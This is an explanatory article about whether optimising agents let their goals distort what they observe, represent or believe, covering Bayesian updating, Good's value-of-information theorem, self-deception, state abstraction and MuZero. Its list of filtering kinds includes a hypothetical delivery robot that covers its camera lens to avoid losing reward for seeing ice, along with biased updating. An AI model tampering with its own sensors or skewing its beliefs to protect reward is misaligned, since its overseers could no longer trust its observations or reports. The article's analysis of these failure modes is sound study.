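# Do optimising agents filter their observations to fit their goals?

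## What does it mean for an agent to filter its observations?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs, warehouse robots and people hunting for a flat are all agents in this sense. In the textbook account, an agent works out what the world is like as well as its evidence allows, then uses its goals only to choose between actions. People often don't fit this account. For example, they leave tax letters unopened, and they find the holes in an argument faster when they dislike its conclusion. Researchers disagree about whether this is a quirk of human brains or something that comes with having goals at all.

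### From observation to action

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town. It can take a short route down a street that may be icy, or a long route that is slow but safe.

The standard formalism for such a case is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes as a loop. At each moment the world is in some state, which includes where the robot is and whether the street has ice on it. The robot receives only an observation, here a camera image, which depends on the state but doesn't fully reveal it. The environment is called partly observed because different states can produce the same image, as black ice and wet tarmac can. The robot then acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the robot receives a new image. A policy is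 the rule that chooses the next action based on the task and the history of observations and actions.

Between the image and the action come a belief and a plan. Bayes's rule gives the belief. Suppose the robot starts out 20 per cent confident that the street is icy, and its camera then picks up a glint. Ice produces such a glint 80 per cent of the time, and bare tarmac 20 per cent of the time. The new probability of ice is

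P(ice | glint) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The robot should choose the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A utility is a number expressing how much an agent prefers an outcome. Suppose a clear run down the short street has a utility of 10, a slip −10 and the long route 4, and that ice always causes a slip. The short street then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 before the glint and 0 after it. So the robot should take the short street before the glint and the long route after it, switching when the probability of ice passes 30 per cent.

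The numbers 10, −10 and 4 appear nowhere in the first calculation. How much the robot would dislike a slip has no bearing on how likely the ice is. Filtering, as the word is used here, is any effect of an agent's goals on what it observes, represents, believes or considers, which is to say any way for those three numbers to reach the earlier stages of the loop. (Engineers use the same word for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, a different thing altogether.)

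Real systems rarely do these calculations explicitly. A reinforcement learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. It may also learn a world model, an internal means of predicting what it will observe and what its actions will cause. Zhu stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe Bayesian reasoning as starting with a large collection of possible worlds and ruling out those that the observations contradict. They point out that an agent that is itself part of the world is too small to store even one of these worlds in full detail. Every physical agent therefore has to leave something out of its model, and its goals are an obvious guide to what it can omit.

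### Five kinds of filtering

Goals can affect the loop at several points, so the robot may end up on the ice, or take the long route needlessly, for different reasons.

- In *selective sampling*, the agent chooses, because of its goals, what to look at or try, and so what data it receives. The robot reaches the corner and does not turn its camera down the icy street. Its belief stays at 20 per cent, which is a perfectly fair estimate for a robot that has not looked.
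- *Selective representation* means keeping only some features of an observation, because the others do not matter to the goal. This time the camera does point down the street. But the robot learned to compress its images during summer deliveries, when the sheen of the road made no difference to reward, and the ice does not survive the compression. Later reasoning, however careful, has nothing to work on.
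- *Biased updating* is changing a belief more or less than the evidence warrants because of what one wants to be true. The robot registers the glint and moves from 20 per cent to 25, where Bayes's rule requires 50. Since 25 is below the switching point, it drives on.
- A robot engaged in *selective search* may have the probability exactly right. It plans by simulating routes, and it abandons its simulation of the short street as soon as a slip appears in it. So it never gets as far as discovering that it could have crossed to the gritted pavement. More generally, the agent leaves some possible futures or arguments unexamined because of how good or bad they look.
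- *Sensor tampering* is acting on one's own input channel so that it reports something more favourable than the truth. If the robot loses reward whenever its camera shows ice, covering the lens protects its reward as well as a dry street would.

Filtering in this broad sense is often harmless. A robot samples selectively when it points its camera at the road instead of the sky, and represents selectively when it discards the colours of the shop fronts. A chess program searches selectively when it drops hopeless lines of play. Filtering helps in all three cases. Only biased updating and sensor tampering involve distortion by definition.

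The boundaries are also less clear in a brain than in a diagram. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone noticing a yellowish blob in the corner of their eye. Turning to check whether it is a lion is an action, so a system that learns from reward and punishment can learn to avoid it, even though the purpose of looking is to find something out. Alexander compares this with people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and dread opening the program that would tell them. Behaviour and belief are even harder to separate in politics, where people choose which sources to check while also deciding how far an unwelcome fact should change their beliefs.

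### Rating as bad, ignoring and misbelieving

An agent may rate a state as bad, ignore it, or believe something false about it. Describing an agent as "not wanting to know" tends to conflate these cases, which can be hard to tell apart from the agent's behaviour. For example, a robot that never enters an icy street may have assessed the ice correctly and avoided it, or it may have no concept of ice and take another route out of habit.

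An agent can rate a state as bad without filtering out observations of it. An agent that avoids cliffs wherever it meets them has to change its path when a cliff moves, so something inside it must vary with the cliff's position. If it had deleted cliffs from its picture of the world, it would walk off them. Alexander makes the same point about perception, using the example of a lion. Recognising a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from reward alone would learn to stop recognising lions, and the person would be eaten. He infers that the brain does not train its visual system that way.

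Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each of them a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. The agent need not be perfect: on every goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate. They then show how to read a world model off the agent's choices alone. Their procedure gives the agent either-or goals, which it can satisfy in one of two incompatible ways, and the way it picks reveals which it treats as likelier to succeed. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate that the procedure recovers, then

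|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action makes the robot slip half the time, an agent that never fails on goals with up to 51 sub-goals must encode the chance of slipping to within 0.1. Longer chains of sub-goals tighten this bound, even for an agent that fails often.

The result has gaps, though. If the action causes a slip only 1 per cent of the time, the same agent may be wrong by about 0.02, twice the probability, so it could treat the slip as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues prove that no informative bound exists for agents that are good only at goals concerning the next step. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world, which the robot does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach beyond that assumption. Finally, the theorem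 requires competence across a range of goals, but the robot with the bakery habit has one goal and one route, and it could avoid the ice for years without representing it.

This suggests that we can tell the cases apart by changing the goal. For example, we could ask the robot to spread grit on icy streets. It would drive straight to them if it had rated the ice as bad, but wander about if its image compression had lost the ice.

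Ignoring something is also different from holding a false belief about it. The robot that abandons its simulations ignores what would happen on the short street, but its belief about the ice is correct. The robot whose estimate moves only to 25 per cent takes the glint into account but still gets the answer wrong. One condition can also lead to another over time, since an agent that wrongly rates a street as bad may never gather the evidence that would correct its mistake.

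### Motivated reasoning and self-deception

Most of what researchers know about filtering in people falls under two headings, and neither matches any single kind in the list above.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define motivated reasoning by its result: people are more likely to arrive at conclusions they want to arrive at. Kunda (1990) had proposed a mechanism, in which motivation works through a biased set of strategies for "accessing, constructing, and evaluating beliefs". Accessing and constructing beliefs are mostly selective search through memory and arguments, while biased updating happens when people evaluate them. Hutmacher and colleagues also list selective exposure among their keywords, which is a form of sampling, such as reading a newspaper that agrees with you. Neither account requires the conclusion to be false.

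Self-deception requires a false belief. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman whose firm shows signs of failing. At some level she is aware of the signs, but she insists that business is improving and takes out a loan on that basis. Philosophers long modelled such cases on lying to another person. But a liar knows the truth and the victim does not, so a person who lies to herself seems to need both states of mind at once, and to fall for a trick she knows she is playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) divides the responses into two camps. Intentionalists keep the intention to deceive and split the mind, or the process, into parts, so that information in one part can be hidden from another. Revisionists drop the intention, the belief, or both.

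Alfred Mele's revisionist account is the easier one to apply to machines. Its core conditions are that a person acquires a false belief, does so because they treat the relevant data in a motivationally biased way, and has data that favour the opposite conclusion. Suppose a robot sees a second, independent glint from the icy street, which raises the warranted probability of ice to 80 per cent. If it still believed the street was clear because a clear street suited its goals, it would meet all three conditions. Mele later added conditions about conscious doubt and reflective reasoning, and it is much less obvious that a robot could meet those.

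The cases that philosophers discuss are spread across several kinds of filtering:

- Allison misreads the evidence that her daughter has learning difficulties, which is biased updating.
- Ellen says she is doing well in biology but avoids her test results and her teacher's emails, which is selective sampling.
- An official destroys the records of her own crimes and plants false ones, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later the files convince her that she is innocent. That is very close to sensor tampering with a delay.

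Selective representation is a poor fit for self-deception, because a person whose senses never passed on the evidence is merely uninformed. Avoiding evidence is not always self-deception either. On the philosopher Richard Holton's view, someone who cheerfully admits to ignoring awkward data is wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

The strong thesis is that any optimiser filters its observations by nature, while the weak thesis is that some architectures do so under some conditions. Read literally, the strong thesis is almost too easy to defend, because anything that moves around in pursuit of a goal affects what it sees. The version worth debating is about filtering that leaves the agent with worse beliefs or choices than it could otherwise have had.

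Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, comes closest to claiming that optimising agents filter their observations to fit their goals. People do not keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full, which seems to count against the claim. Byrnes explains that the brain's world model learns from prediction errors, while reward trains decisions. But decisions include what to read, whom to talk to and what to think about, and these determine what the world model learns from. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent cannot adopt the belief at will, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories and come to believe it through ordinary learning.

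Byrnes then poses a dilemma for anyone designing an artificial mind. If the system can apply its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking and to choosing what it learns from, its desires can influence its beliefs. If it can't, he doubts that it will ever do innovative science at a human level. He finds this "pretty watertight", but the second half is a forecast about capability that he doesn't prove. His example of a system that can't do this was GPT-4, but Zhu describes language models that have since been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and tool use. Byrnes's claim is also weaker than the unqualified strong thesis. He accepts that an AI could keep its desires from contaminating its beliefs if it gave up a crippling amount of competence or learning speed, and he expects a sufficiently smart AI to learn habits that correct most of the contamination.

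The forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* treats the human case as an accident, which fits the weak thesis. Its example is a person playing a computer game at ten in the evening who decides that this turn is not a natural stopping point. On this account, an old, short-sighted planner in the brain is searching for whatever will keep the good feeling going, and it now has to get past a newer planner that takes tomorrow into account. Evolution has not had time to make the two work together, and a better-designed mind would not have the problem.

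Byrnes replied that motivated reasoning needs no more explanation than humans' inability to fly, because a process that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn on its own to avoid unpleasant ones. The two accounts lead to different predictions about other mammals. If motivated reasoning comes from a recent addition to the human brain, other mammals should mostly lack it, but if it comes from the basic algorithm of planning, they should share it. Byrnes knew of no evidence either way, and asked how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse ever engages in motivated reasoning.

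## Would an ideal decision maker ever turn down free information?

The robot that never turns its camera down the icy street passes up free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in a short note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that an ideal agent has no reason to do this. If an agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule, looking at free evidence before a choice never lowers its expected utility, and raises it whenever the evidence might change what the agent does. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this idea in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

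### A venture and a test

Suppose an agent can accept or decline a business venture that has a 0.6 probability of being good. Accepting pays +10 if the venture is good and −10 if it is bad, while declining pays 0. Without further information, accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Suppose the agent can also use a free test that gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. The test gives a good verdict with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the agent's confidence in the venture then rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86 per cent. It gives a bad verdict with probability 0.44, and the agent's confidence then falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 27 per cent, so the agent should decline. Accepting only after a good verdict is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4, so the test is worth 2.

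All of that gain comes from the ventures the agent now declines. If the test were right only 60 per cent of the time, a bad verdict would leave the venture at even odds. Accepting would then be no worse than declining, and the test would be worth nothing. But it would never be worth less than nothing, and the proof explains why. Write K for the possible states of the world, A for the available acts, e for the possible results of the test and U for utility. Then

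value of choosing now = max over A of Σₑ Σ_K P(e | K) P(K) U(A, K)

value of looking first = Σₑ max over A of Σ_K P(e | K) P(K) U(A, K)

In the second line, the agent sees a result, updates by Bayes's rule and picks the best act. Bayes's rule divides by P(e), and averaging over the results multiplies by P(e) again, so P(e) cancels. The two lines then differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over results. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, while an agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover them all. The agent that looks first could always pick that same act whatever the result, so it can't do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each American state does at least as well in total as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

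The proof is short, but it relies on several assumptions:

- Utility depends on the act and the state of the world, and not on what the agent believes.
- Looking costs nothing, in computation as well as in money and time.
- Looking changes neither the state of the world nor the options. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights the match to make sure that it is dry.
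- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule and then choose well by its present standards.
- Exactly one of the possible results occurs, and the agent can tell which.
- The agent uses ordinary expected utility, with a single probability for each state, and its choice of act is not itself evidence about the state.

An agent can have a good reason to refuse free information when any one of these fails.

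### Dread

Suppose that a bad verdict also makes the agent miserable, lowering its utility by c. Testing is then worth 4 − 0.44c, against 2 for accepting without testing, so the agent refuses the test once c exceeds 2/0.44, or about 4.5. It is still maximising expected utility, but its utility depends on its beliefs as well as on how the venture turns out. The agent is sampling selectively, but its updating is not biased. Its beliefs remain accurate, since an agent that has not run the test should be 60 per cent confident.

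Not all dread has this effect. Suppose the misery is proportional to the probability that the venture is bad, at a rate of d. Before the test, the misery is 0.4d. After the test, the probability of a bad venture is either 14 per cent or 73 per cent, so the expected misery is (0.56 × 0.143 + 0.44 × 0.727)d, which is also 0.4d. The two are equal because a Bayesian's expected confidence after a test always equals their confidence before it. Proportional dread therefore leaves the value of the test unchanged at 2. To justify avoiding the test, misery has to grow faster than the probability of a bad venture. For example, someone might hardly worry about a 40 per cent risk but be unable to sleep at 73 per cent.

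A dreading agent still wants its decision to be a good one. The survey *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* separates people who would rather not know something from people who would rather not use it. An agent that only dreads the verdict could let a discreet deputy read it and make the choice. (Some economists go further and let agents choose their beliefs outright, trading comfort against the cost of bad decisions.)

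### Agents that distrust their future selves

People who avoid information often expect to misuse it. Suppose a smoker will get 4 units of pleasure from a cigarette tomorrow and later suffer either 6 or 14 units of harm, with equal probability. Today the smoker weighs pleasure and harm equally and wants to abstain. Tomorrow the smoker will count later harm at half its size. Half of the expected harm of 10 is 5, which still exceeds 4, so a smoker who doesn't know which harm to expect will abstain.

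A free report would reveal the true harm. If the harm is 14, nothing changes. If it is 6, tomorrow's smoker will count it as 3 and smoke, which today's smoker regards as a net loss of 2. The report is therefore worth −1 today, and the smoker should not read it.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse this kind of conflict as a game between the successive selves of one person, who can learn about the harm for free but can't commit to future behaviour. In some equilibria the person deliberately stops learning, and Carrillo and Mariotti prove that these equilibria leave the selves better off than the one with complete learning. Ignorance substitutes for willpower here, so a smoker who could lock the cigarettes away would have no reason to avoid the report.

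An agent can also share its future self's preferences but doubt its future reasoning. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. A mild bet wins or loses $1, a wild one wins $2 or loses $10, and she can also decline to bet. If she watches the first toss come up heads, she should become two-thirds confident of heads on the second. The mild bet on heads is then worth 1/3 and the wild one −2. But Ann suspects, with probability ε, that she will overreact to the first toss and take the wild bet. Watching is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. (Neth sets her inflated confidence at 90 per cent, where the two bets tie exactly, so the example needs her to overreact slightly more than that.)

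Even if Ann never overreacts, it is enough that she can't rule it out, and Neth argues that no sensible agent could. Whether a mind will follow Bayes's rule tomorrow is an empirical question, and strokes and drugs can stop it from doing so. Neth adds that AI agents, like anything physical, can malfunction too. Blind grading makes sense on the same grounds, because a teacher may know in advance that a student's name will sway them more than it should.

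Skyrms identifies the condition that Ann's case violates. An agent must trust its future opinions. If it supposes that it will later assign a claim a probability of x, it must assign the claim x now, on that supposition. Ulysses fails this condition before he meets the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless but doesn't take this as a sign that they are. When the condition is met, Good's theorem holds even if the agent can't say in advance what it might learn, or learns only by thinking.

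In Ahmed and Salow's counterexample, the observer has no weakness of will and reasons correctly. The observer looks at a clock with 60 unmarked positions and can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it down only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, which is false. The observer is misled in the same way at every position. If offered two 60-cent tickets, one paying $1 if the position is even and the other paying $1 if it is odd, the observer would therefore buy the losing ticket after every glance, and can work this out beforehand.

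The case requires that the observer not know exactly what they have learned, since otherwise they could deduce the position from the range. It is disputed whether evidence can be like that. The observer must also spread their confidence fairly evenly over the range. If they were 80 per cent confident in the middle position, they would buy the winning ticket after looking, so they should look.

### Visible knowledge and costly thought

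Looking can also change an agent's options, because other people react to it. Suppose someone owns a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or a copy. A genuine one is worth 100 to the owner and 120 to a collector, and a copy is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, the owner values it at 50 and the collector at 60, and they can agree on 55. But suppose the collector knows that the owner has had it appraised, but doesn't know the result. An offer below 100 would then buy only a copy, and an offer of 100 or more would buy a painting worth 60 to the collector on average. The collector therefore doesn't buy, and the owner keeps a painting with an expected value of 50 instead of selling it for 55.

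If the appraisal were secret, though, the owner could sell a copy for 55 and keep a genuine painting worth 100, for an average of 77.5. So the information is still valuable, and the damage comes from the collector's reaction to the owner having it. To avoid that damage, the owner has to convince the collector that they haven't seen an appraisal. Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic ignorance and information design*, study agents who can publicly commit to leaving their private signals unread. *The value of ignorance* analyses a contracting problem in which the agent can gather private information before the contract is made. With two possible states of the world, the agent is not perfectly informed in any equilibrium, even if information is free.

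The computation needed to use evidence is a more mundane reason for an agent to ignore it. If analysing the venture's test result costs more than 2, the agent should skip it. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* observes that working statisticians often estimate parameters without using all the available evidence, because using all of it would be too unwieldy. Skyrms gives an extreme case in which free information never runs out and the agent can always postpone its decision, so an agent that insisted on using all of it would never act.

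### Other decision rules

Some alternatives to expected utility lead an agent to refuse free information even when it expects to process the evidence perfectly. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square that probability, in which case it would value the blind venture at −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8 and decline it.

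This agent would turn down a free test that is right 65 per cent of the time. After a good verdict it would be about 74 per cent confident, would value the venture at about 0.8, and would accept. But before the test, the plan of accepting only after a good verdict carries a 14 per cent chance of losing 10, a 47 per cent chance of nothing and a 39 per cent chance of winning 10. That plan is worth −10 + 0.86² × 10 + 0.39² × 10, or about −1.1, so the agent would rather decline the venture now than see the result. It would take the 80 per cent test, because the plan is then worth about 0.8.

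Representing uncertainty by a range of probabilities causes similar trouble. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 3 for heads and loses 1 for tails, for an expected gain of 1. A second coin has a completely unknown bias. If someone reveals only whether the two coins landed the same way, the fair coin's probability of heads becomes either the second coin's unknown probability of heads or one minus it, which could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that judges bets by the worst probability in its range will now refuse the bet, whichever answer it hears. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that ignoring information can avoid this widening, which statisticians call dilation. For such agents, Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) favours rules that permit avoiding free evidence over rules that require avoiding it.

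An agent that follows evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how things are likely to be given that one performs it, may turn down free information in Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, but if it looked inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, and Skyrms concludes that the agent will refuse to look. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why the proof that agents should accept free information fails here. An agent that is sure it won't look is also nearly sure that the box is full, and the proof uses that probability to calculate the value of looking, even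 though looking would change it.

Philosophers disagree about whether these refusals count against the decision rules. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, know of no theory except Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved prior that never allows an agent to pay to avoid free data. Buchak considers the negative value of information a serious drawback of her own theory. Neth replies that expected utility theory produces refusals too, as Ann shows, so it has no advantage here. This reply seems to overlook why the agents refuse. Ann avoids the coin toss because she expects to make a mistake, whereas the cautious investor avoids a test that it expects to interpret correctly.

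### What an optimal policy can ignore

Under Good's theorem, an agent can ignore evidence that couldn't improve its choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find such evidence from a diagram of the problem, without knowing any probabilities. The diagram, called a causal influence diagram, has arrows from causes to effects and separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility and everything else. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

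An observation is material if deleting its arrow into the decision lowers the best achievable expected utility. The agent can ignore an observation at no loss if the decision and the other observations block every path between it and the utilities that the decision can affect. Where a path runs through a chain of causes or out from a common cause, knowing the middle variable blocks it. Where two arrows meet at a common effect, the path is blocked unless the agent knows that effect or something downstream of it.

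The delivery robot can illustrate both rules. A second copy of the same camera image adds nothing, because the first copy blocks the path from the second copy to the ice. Whether the robot can safely ignore a street lamp depends on what else it has seen. Lamps don't cause ice, so knowing whether the lamp is on doesn't by itself help the robot predict ice. But if the robot has seen a glint that either a lamp or ice could have produced, it should check the lamp, because a lit lamp would make ice less likely.

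Everitt and colleagues prove that this criterion is as good as any based on the diagram alone. A variable it marks as useless is useless whatever the probabilities and utilities are, and any other variable is worth knowing for at least one choice of them. The proof covers only problems with a single decision, but these include choosing a whole policy once in a fully observed environment. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that the school affects the quality of education, which affects grades, and that gender affects neither. An optimal predictor can then ignore gender but may need the school.

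### Ideal agents and trained ones

Good's theorem shows that an agent that meets all the assumptions cannot gain by refusing relevant free evidence. It cannot gain by updating in a biased way either. If the agent in the venture example lowered its confidence only to 55 per cent after a bad verdict, instead of 27, it would accept every venture and lose the 2 that the test was worth. Nor could it plan an inquiry to raise its own confidence, because its expected confidence after any inquiry equals its current confidence. An ideal version of the reader who searches for news about violent socialists would remember choosing the search terms and discount the fifty stories accordingly. The strong thesis is therefore false if it claims that every possible optimiser filters its observations in a way that leaves it worse off.

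Most real optimisers acquire their habits through training, and the theorem is a poor guide to those habits. This is partly because it values information by the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose an agent believes that only 10 per cent of ventures are good, when the true figure is 60. Even a good verdict from the test would raise its confidence only to 31 per cent, so it would decline the venture whatever the result and see no value in testing. An agent with accurate beliefs would test, act on the verdict and earn an average of 4 per venture. The mistaken agent earns nothing, but its behaviour is still consistent with the theorem.

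A reinforcement learner may not calculate the value of information. It will learn to look before acting if looking led to more reward during training, but the reward may itself penalise bad news. A robot that loses reward whenever its camera shows ice faces something very like the dread cost c. Everitt and colleagues intend their diagrams to help predict how trained systems behave, but the criterion describes optimal policies, and training may not produce one. A slightly suboptimal policy can skip any observation whose value is smaller than the policy's shortfall in expected reward.

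## Which parts of the world can a goal-directed system leave out?

Evidence that couldn't change an optimal agent's choice is useless to the agent, but storing it takes up memory. An agent with limited memory therefore does better if it compresses its observations, keeping the features that bear on its goals and discarding the rest. This selective representation is usually good engineering, but it causes problems if the agent's goal changes, because the new goal may depend on features the agent discarded.

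### Merging states

Suppose a robot works in a flat whose four rooms form a ring: kitchen, hall, living room, bedroom. At each step it can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay where it is. A television, visible from every room, shows a ship or a horse, with an even chance of each at every step. Four rooms and two pictures make eight states. The robot's charger is in the kitchen, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends there.

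A state abstraction sorts states into groups so that the agent can treat each group as a single state. The natural abstraction here ignores the picture, which leaves one group for each of the four rooms. The robot loses nothing by using it, because it passes a strict test called bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of states with the same probability. The hall with the ship on screen and the hall with the horse on screen meet both conditions.

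The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the kitchen door locked itself whenever the ship was on screen. The reward would still not depend on the picture, but a robot outside the door would need to know the picture to predict whether it could get in, so ignoring the picture everywhere would fail the test. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a case where the merging is safe, in which an abstraction keeps the location and dirtiness of the dishes in a room and ignores the wallpaper.

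Weaker tests allow more merging. One groups two states if every action has the same long-run value in both. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that bisimulation draws finer distinctions because it must also match rewards and dynamics. For example, the weaker test could group a corridor that always leads to a reward of 1 with one that leads to a reward of 2 half the time, which is harmless unless the robot has to avoid risk.

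Merging rooms can also discard information the robot needs for its original goal. The hall and the bedroom are equally good places to be, since each is one step from the charger. But the charger is clockwise from one and anticlockwise from the other, so a robot that recorded only how good each room was couldn't determine which way to go.

### Getting only the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to world models. Many planners evaluate a policy by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, which gives each state a new value:

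new value = average of (reward now + γ × old value of the next state)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the average covers the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. A value function assigns a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

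Suppose the robot's world model wrongly has the television frozen on its current picture. The error makes no difference to value functions that depend only on the room, and these are the only ones needed to plan a route to the charger. A full model of the flat contains 24 probabilities that the television will show the ship next, one for each combination of eight states and three actions, and all 24 could be wrong without changing any value update.

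The two models are no longer equivalent once we add a value function that assigns 10 to states with the ship and 0 to states with the horse. With γ at 0.9 and no immediate reward, the correct update is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in every state, but the frozen model gives 9 if the ship is showing and 0 if the horse is.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, meaning those that give the same value updates as the true model. With all possible policies and value functions included, only the true model is left. They also tested the principle on a maze of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. They gathered data with random actions, then trained some models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to produce accurate value updates. Planning with the value-trained models produced better policies,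 especially when the models were small and had no capacity to spare for irrelevant details.

Four states are no longer enough for the charger robot if its goal changes to depend on the picture in the living room. Suppose it now gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays there in front of the ship, and a penalty of 1 for each step it stays in front of the horse. With all eight states, it can stay for the ship and leave for the horse, which gives an average reward of 0.5 per decision in the living room. With four states, it must treat both pictures alike, so staying gives an average reward of 0, the same as leaving, and no planning with the four-state model can improve on that.

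### Putting a price on attention

State abstraction either keeps a distinction or drops it. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory called rational inattention, in which agents can pay for more or less precise information. The agent chooses a signal Z about the state K, and then an act A based on the signal, so as to maximise

E[U(A, K)] − λ I(K; Z)

The second term is the cost of attention. I(K; Z) is the mutual information between the world and the signal:

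I(K; Z) = Σ P(k, z) log₂ [ P(k, z) / (P(k) P(z)) ]

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the world on average, and λ is the penalty per bit. Including this penalty drops the assumption, essential to Good's theorem, that an agent can observe without penalty.

Each decision by the robot in the living room can be treated separately. If the robot reads the picture correctly with probability q and stays only when it reads a ship, its average reward is q − 0.5. Suppose each bit of information it takes in reduces that reward by 0.5. A perfect reading provides one bit, which cancels the 0.5 it earns. A reading that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.3 and provides only about 0.28 bits, which subtracts 0.14 and leaves 0.16. No other level of accuracy leaves more. If the stakes doubled, the best accuracy would be 94 per cent, and if the robot's only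 goal were its charger, it would gather no information about the picture.

The robot's beliefs are still well calibrated. After a reading of "ship", it should be 80 per cent confident that a ship is there, and it will be right 80 per cent of the time. But it may stop looking for rare events. If the ship appeared on fewer than one step in five, the robot's best plan would be to leave every time without looking, even though it would value the ship as much as before.

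### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans with a model that learns only what matters for reward, value and policy. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules of the game. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games without being given the rules, and beat the previous best results on Atari video games.

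In MuZero, one network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A second network uses a hidden state and an action to predict the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions are promising. Training runs this model several steps forward from a real position and compares its predictions with the rewards MuZero received, the actions its search favoured, and a value estimated from later rewards and further search. Training doesn't require the hidden state to predict the next image, so the model can learn whatever internal rules make planning work.

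*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of how well those internal rules predict rewards. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

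When MuZero's own policy chose the actions, the errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily with sequence length, so the models weren't truly value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data. Errors were larger still for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate values for the policies that the same agent learned later. A planner can't discover a better policy if its model doesn't show that the policy is better.

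He et al. also ran the search without the learned policy that normally guides it. In Cart Pole, this unguided search worked to some extent, but much less well than when it used the true rules in place of the learned model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. MuZero normally avoids this problem because its learned policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

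These results show that a model built for one way of behaving can mislead an agent considering another, even when the reward stays the same. They don't show that the models failed because they left out too much, since a model trained to predict whole images would also have little data about unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues suspect that such a model would generalise better when data is scarce, but they didn't test one.

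### What a general agent has to keep

MuZero learns one game at a time, with one kind of reward, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues limits what an agent can leave out if it is competent at many goals. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the world fully and doesn't randomise its choices. It also assumes that the world has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

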